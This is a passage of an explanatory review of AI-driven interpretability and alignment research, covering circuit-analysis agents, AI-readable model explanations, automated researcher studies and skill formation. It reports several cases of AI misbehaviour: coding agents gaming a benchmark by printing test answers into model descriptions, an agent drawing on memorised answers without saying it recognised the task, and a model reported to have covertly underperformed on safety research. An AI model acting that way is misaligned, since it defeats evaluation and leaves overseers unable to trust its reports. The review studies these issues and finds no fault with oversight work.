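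*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) put the same labels through two harder tests. The first checked whether a neuron activates on every text that mentions the concept in its label, and on no others. The second intervened on the neuron to check whether the model uses it to handle that concept. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts named.

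Researchers have since extended the method to sparse autoencoders, as in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). People will read only a small share of the labels, but they can use the rest as an index. A researcher who wants to know how a model handles medical advice can search for features with relevant labels and start her experiments there. She may learn a lot from running those experiments, but the score doesn't measure how much. It comes from a simulatability test in which an AI model, rather than a person, predicts a neuron's activity from its label.

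### An agent that chooses its own experiments

A label for one neuron leaves out how the parts of a network work together. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent that studies circuits (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026). It starts from a circuit whose components people have already identified and has to work out what each one does.

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025. It can use the logit lens, patch activations and see which tokens an attention head attends to. In each round it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments, often writing its own prompts for them. For example, one circuit it studied completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To test whether a head in this circuit responds to people or to grammatical roles, the agent wrote a similar sentence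 about a company sending a proposal to a client. Once the agent has described every component, Claude groups those with similar roles.

Haklay and colleagues tried this on six tasks that human researchers had already analysed. The smallest circuit had eight attention heads, which help GPT-2 complete acronyms, and the largest had 64, which help a LLaMA model remember which object is in which box. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each analysis of a component. GPT-5 then judged the agent's descriptions by matching each one to a published human description. The agent agreed with the human researchers fairly often, though usually not on everything.

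The team compared the agent with a much simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results in a single prompt and wrote descriptions without running any more experiments. This one-shot system did about as well. By this measure, letting the agent design its own experiments brought no consistent benefit.

One reason to distrust the measure is that Claude may have known some of the answers. When the team asked it about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any results, it listed the circuit's heads by layer and number and described their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. Anyone reading the agent's reports would probably have missed Claude's prior knowledge, because it didn't mention that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the original paper's vocabulary, and still made mistakes. On the boxes task, Claude showed no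 direct memory of the paper but could guess an algorithm much like the published one.

To see how much the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues replaced each experimental result with a mixture,

$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{real result} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled result},$$

and increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Both systems did substantially worse once $\alpha$ passed 0.7, which wouldn't happen if they were only reciting the paper. Below that they did nearly as well as with clean data, either because they remembered the answers or because they could still see the pattern through the noise. So memory can't account for everything, but the experiment doesn't reveal how much it contributed.

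The published answers were not always right either. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then tested the head on 150 ordinary text passages and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. That is far more than chance in a passage with dozens of tokens, so the label is partly accurate, but anyone using it to predict where the head attends most would be wrong more often than right. In the task with the boxes, both AI systems also found several heads that didn't consistently behave as the published account described.

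An agent can therefore lose marks for a correct answer, or gain them for an answer it only remembered. The 42 percent result also shows how people can learn from an agent's work. The agent's experiments gave the researchers a reason to doubt a published claim, so they tested it on more data. They now know something about that head that the people who named it did not, because they checked the agent's answer instead of simply marking it wrong.

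Haklay and colleagues also tried a test that needs no human answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The size of the change gives a distance between any two heads, and a good grouping puts heads with small distances together. Let $d_{\text{own}}$ be a head's average distance to the others in its group, and $d_{\text{other}}$ its average distance to the nearest other group. Its score is

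$$\frac{d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{own}}}{\max(d_{\text{own}}, d_{\text{other}})}.$$

A head at distance 0.2 from its own group and 0.5 from the nearest other group scores 0.6. A head in the wrong group gets a negative score. The table shows the average score over all heads for five of the tasks.

| Task | Random groups | Human experts | Agent, average run | One-shot, average run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
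| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts did at least as well as the AI systems did on average on every task, and much better on the largest circuit. The AI systems' best runs sometimes beat the experts, scoring 0.30 on acronyms against the experts' 0.16. This is decent evidence that people still had an advantage over a 2025 model, by a standard that doesn't assume the people were right. The study didn't measure whether the agent's descriptions helped anyone predict what the models would do, so it doesn't provide evidence about readers.

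### Explanations designed for AI readers

If AI systems do more of the interpreting, they may also become the main readers of explanations. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) accept this in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* and design tools for AI readers. Their tools predict a number from a table of data, such as the price of a house from facts about it. The underlying models are far simpler than a language model, so the work is about how to present a model rather than what happens inside large networks.

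A coding agent rewrites a predictive model again and again, trying to improve two scores. One is accuracy across 65 datasets. The other is how many questions a language model can answer after reading only the text that the predictive model prints about itself. Suppose the text is

$$y = 2.98x_0 + 1.97x_1 + 0.03x_2 + 0.01.$$

Some questions require finding the model's prediction from its inputs. For example, when $x_0$ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, the model predicts 5.97. Others require working backwards from a prediction, such as finding that $x_0$ must be 3 for the model to predict 8.95. In one of the paper's examples, the language model passed three tests on a similar equation but failed one that required working backwards, even though the equation contained all the information it needed.

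The results were good by the researchers' measures. One new tool came close to the accuracy of the best black-box method, and the language model answered 71 percent of the questions about it, compared with 17 percent of those about the black box. Singh and colleagues also gave the new tools to four AI data analysts. The analysts' scores on a benchmark of 13 datasets rose by 8 to 73 percent, with the weaker analysts gaining most. Another language model graded their analyses against ones by human experts.

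The coding agents also found ways to cheat. Some of their tools printed the answers to the test questions as part of the model's description. The researchers caught this by testing the tools on 157 questions the agents had not seen, and those tools did much worse.

Some of the honest tools have a less obvious problem. One prints a simple equation but makes its predictions with a more complicated calculation. The equation helps readers get approximately right answers, but readers who take it to be the whole model will be misled wherever it differs from the calculation. In the terms used for neural networks, the designers have given up some faithfulness to gain simulatability. People face the same trade-off when they read a pruned circuit diagram, though they can at least ask what the pruning removed.

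Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures what people can interpret, and leave the question to future user studies. There are reasons to expect some overlap between what language models and people can interpret. The coding agents made many of their tools readable by strictly limiting the number of inputs or the depth of a decision tree, and short descriptions help people too. People also find it harder to judge the effect of a change than to make a plain prediction, as Lage and colleagues found with their aliens. But a language model can read an equation with 20 terms at once, while a person would need pencil and paper. A simple way to measure the overlap would be to put the 157 questions to people. If it were small, people would need an AI system to tell them what the explanation means, and would be one step further from the model.

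### Do human ideas still improve the results?

People could keep a part in AI-run research by supplying the ideas. The best evidence on how much this helps comes from outside interpretability, in studies of agents that look for ways to train better-behaved models. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported on teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each team worked on one kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or agreeing with a user's mistakes. For up to 48 hours, the agents proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about half an hour, and saw how it scored. The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

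$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}},$$

averaged over several benchmarks in a way that gives zero if any one of them fails to improve. The best method against deception reached 82 percent.

The researchers also paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. Each had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. The conditions were uneven, since the agents could learn from the results of about 150 attempts and the people couldn't revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues say they don't regard it as a direct comparison.

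Their second experiment bears more closely on human insight. They started 30 new runs, each from one of the human ideas, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to try it faithfully before they could change or drop it. The two sets of runs did about equally well.

People may still have something to add, because the experiment, according to the paper, "does not test whether human ideas help". People chose the problems and the benchmarks, and all the agents began by reading a survey of existing research, which contains plenty of human ideas. On most of the problems, the agents settled on a method that already dominated the literature. The experiment therefore shows that one more idea from an experienced researcher made little difference to agents that had already read other researchers' published work.

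An earlier study from Anthropic had a different result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents try to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. The agents did better when each started with a different, loosely worded research direction, because without one they soon settled on a few similar ideas. Giving them very specific ideas, which Claude had written in advance, made the results much worse. So people may help more by giving agents different broad directions than by telling them what to try, although Chen and colleagues found no benefit from giving five agents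 five different human ideas.

Both of these studies had a score that a computer could calculate. An agent can use such a score to improve a training method by trial and error without knowing why the method works. Interpretability researchers can set up similar contests, and the Google DeepMind team's proxy tasks would work well for this. But if the aim is for people to understand a network, a rising score doesn't show that they do.

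Wen and colleagues think that people can still follow what the agents do. One of the best methods, for example, searches the strong model's activations for a direction that seems to represent truth, and gives more weight to training examples where that direction agrees with the weak teacher. The researchers report needing far less time to understand and verify such ideas than they would need to come up with them. Even so, when they tried another of the top methods on one of Anthropic's production models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They could explain how the method worked, but couldn't predict from that explanation how little it would help there.

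They also expect this to get harder. If developers reward agents only for results, they write, science becomes "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". They suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow. As a more modest safeguard, Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper about its method before seeing any results. A second AI model rejected the method if the paper left out an important detail or didn't match the code. A person can then understand any one of the 1,601 methods, but still has to read its paper to do so.

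### Two papers that the experts rejected

Many research questions don't come with a score. In a Princeton-led study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two AI papers that nobody outside the projects had seen. The agents had six days, \$3,000 for running the model and additional money for experiments. The researchers behind the two papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

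They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering well. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and surveyed the literature. The reviewers also thought their first hypotheses were reasonable. But the agents soon gave up their most ambitious ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and spent the remaining days defending weaker ones.

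In the second paper, which is particularly relevant to interpretability, the agent had to find a way to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the data it was designed for. It tried a few signals from inside the model, and when they failed, it argued that no internal signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". A reader without his expertise might have accepted the claim and abandoned a promising line of research.

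AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults. One wrote that the failure of six hand-designed measures didn't prove that no such measure exists. But the AI reviewers listed the serious faults among many small ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The caveats made the papers more honest but harder to read. The human reviewers found the prose dense even after the team had told the agents to rewrite it, and one complained that the hedging hid what the agent had done.

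The study covers only two questions, and its reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development. They saw mostly the same failures when they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, but companies have released stronger models since, so the findings describe agents in mid-2026 and may not apply to later ones.

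Judging the agents' work took a lot of expertise. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions. The team's summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reports that the core researchers spent more than a hundred hours studying the agents' logs to find out what went wrong. Checking an AI-written account of a neural network could take similar effort, and it may matter more, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly underperformed on safety research.

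### Learning less by delegating

People who will judge AI-run research have to learn how to judge it, and they normally learn by doing research themselves. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects learning when it does part of the work. They recruited 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

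The group with AI averaged 50 percent and the group without it averaged 67 percent, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The biggest difference was on debugging questions, which asked people to find what was wrong with a piece of code. According to Anthropic's account of the trial, the people without AI made more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how to debug. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

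The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 39% |
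| Started with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to check and fix their code | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as those who worked without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 percent. This suggests that people learn more when they use the assistant to understand the code than when they use it only to finish the task, which would support the hope that models can act as teachers. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked good questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

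Other evidence is mixed. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) also concludes that coding agents make people more productive but harm their understanding. Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said they more often lose track of what their code should do when they work with AI, but reported practically no change in how much they find and fix bugs. In *Patterns of Learner-AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (2026), students' reported use of AI had no systematic relation to their scores on tests taken without it. Surveys like these can't separate the effect of AI from differences between the people who use it, so the randomised trial deserves more weight. Larger trials would help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the biggest datasets on AI use contain no measure of learning,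 while experiments that do measure learning have had about a thousand participants at most.

The result probably carries over best to people who are new to interpretability. A student who has an agent patch activations and write up the circuit is much like an engineer who has an assistant write the code. The skill that suffered most in the trial was working out why something is wrong, which people also need for checking an agent's explanation. The PatchLens study found that laypeople wrote their own experiments when a tool left this to them, and an agent that runs everything takes away that opportunity.

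The trial's result applies less well to specialists. It measured what people retained within minutes of first using a library, so it is weak evidence about whether someone with ten years of experience gets worse at a skill by delegating it. Specialists can also use the time they save to study more of a network than they could before. Cammarata, for example, relied on AI tools to audit neurons and still formed his own view of what the neurons were doing, though that view may not be correct.

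Programming and interpretability also differ in their goals. A company can use a working program even if the engineer who requested it learned nothing, so it may accept that loss of learning. An explanation of a network is often useful only because somebody understands it. If an agent writes an accurate account of a circuit but its reader can't predict anything new afterwards, the work may have failed at its main purpose, unless someone needed the account only for one particular decision.

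Jeannot argues that if an AI system can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, institutions will have less reason to train students. Output would rise at first, but eventually fewer people would have enough expertise to evaluate and correct the AI systems. This is an argument rather than a finding, and institutions could respond by training people specifically to check AI-run research. That training would have to include running experiments by hand. Haklay and colleagues knew how to test an attention head without the agent, which allowed them to discover that a published label was wrong 58 percent of the time.
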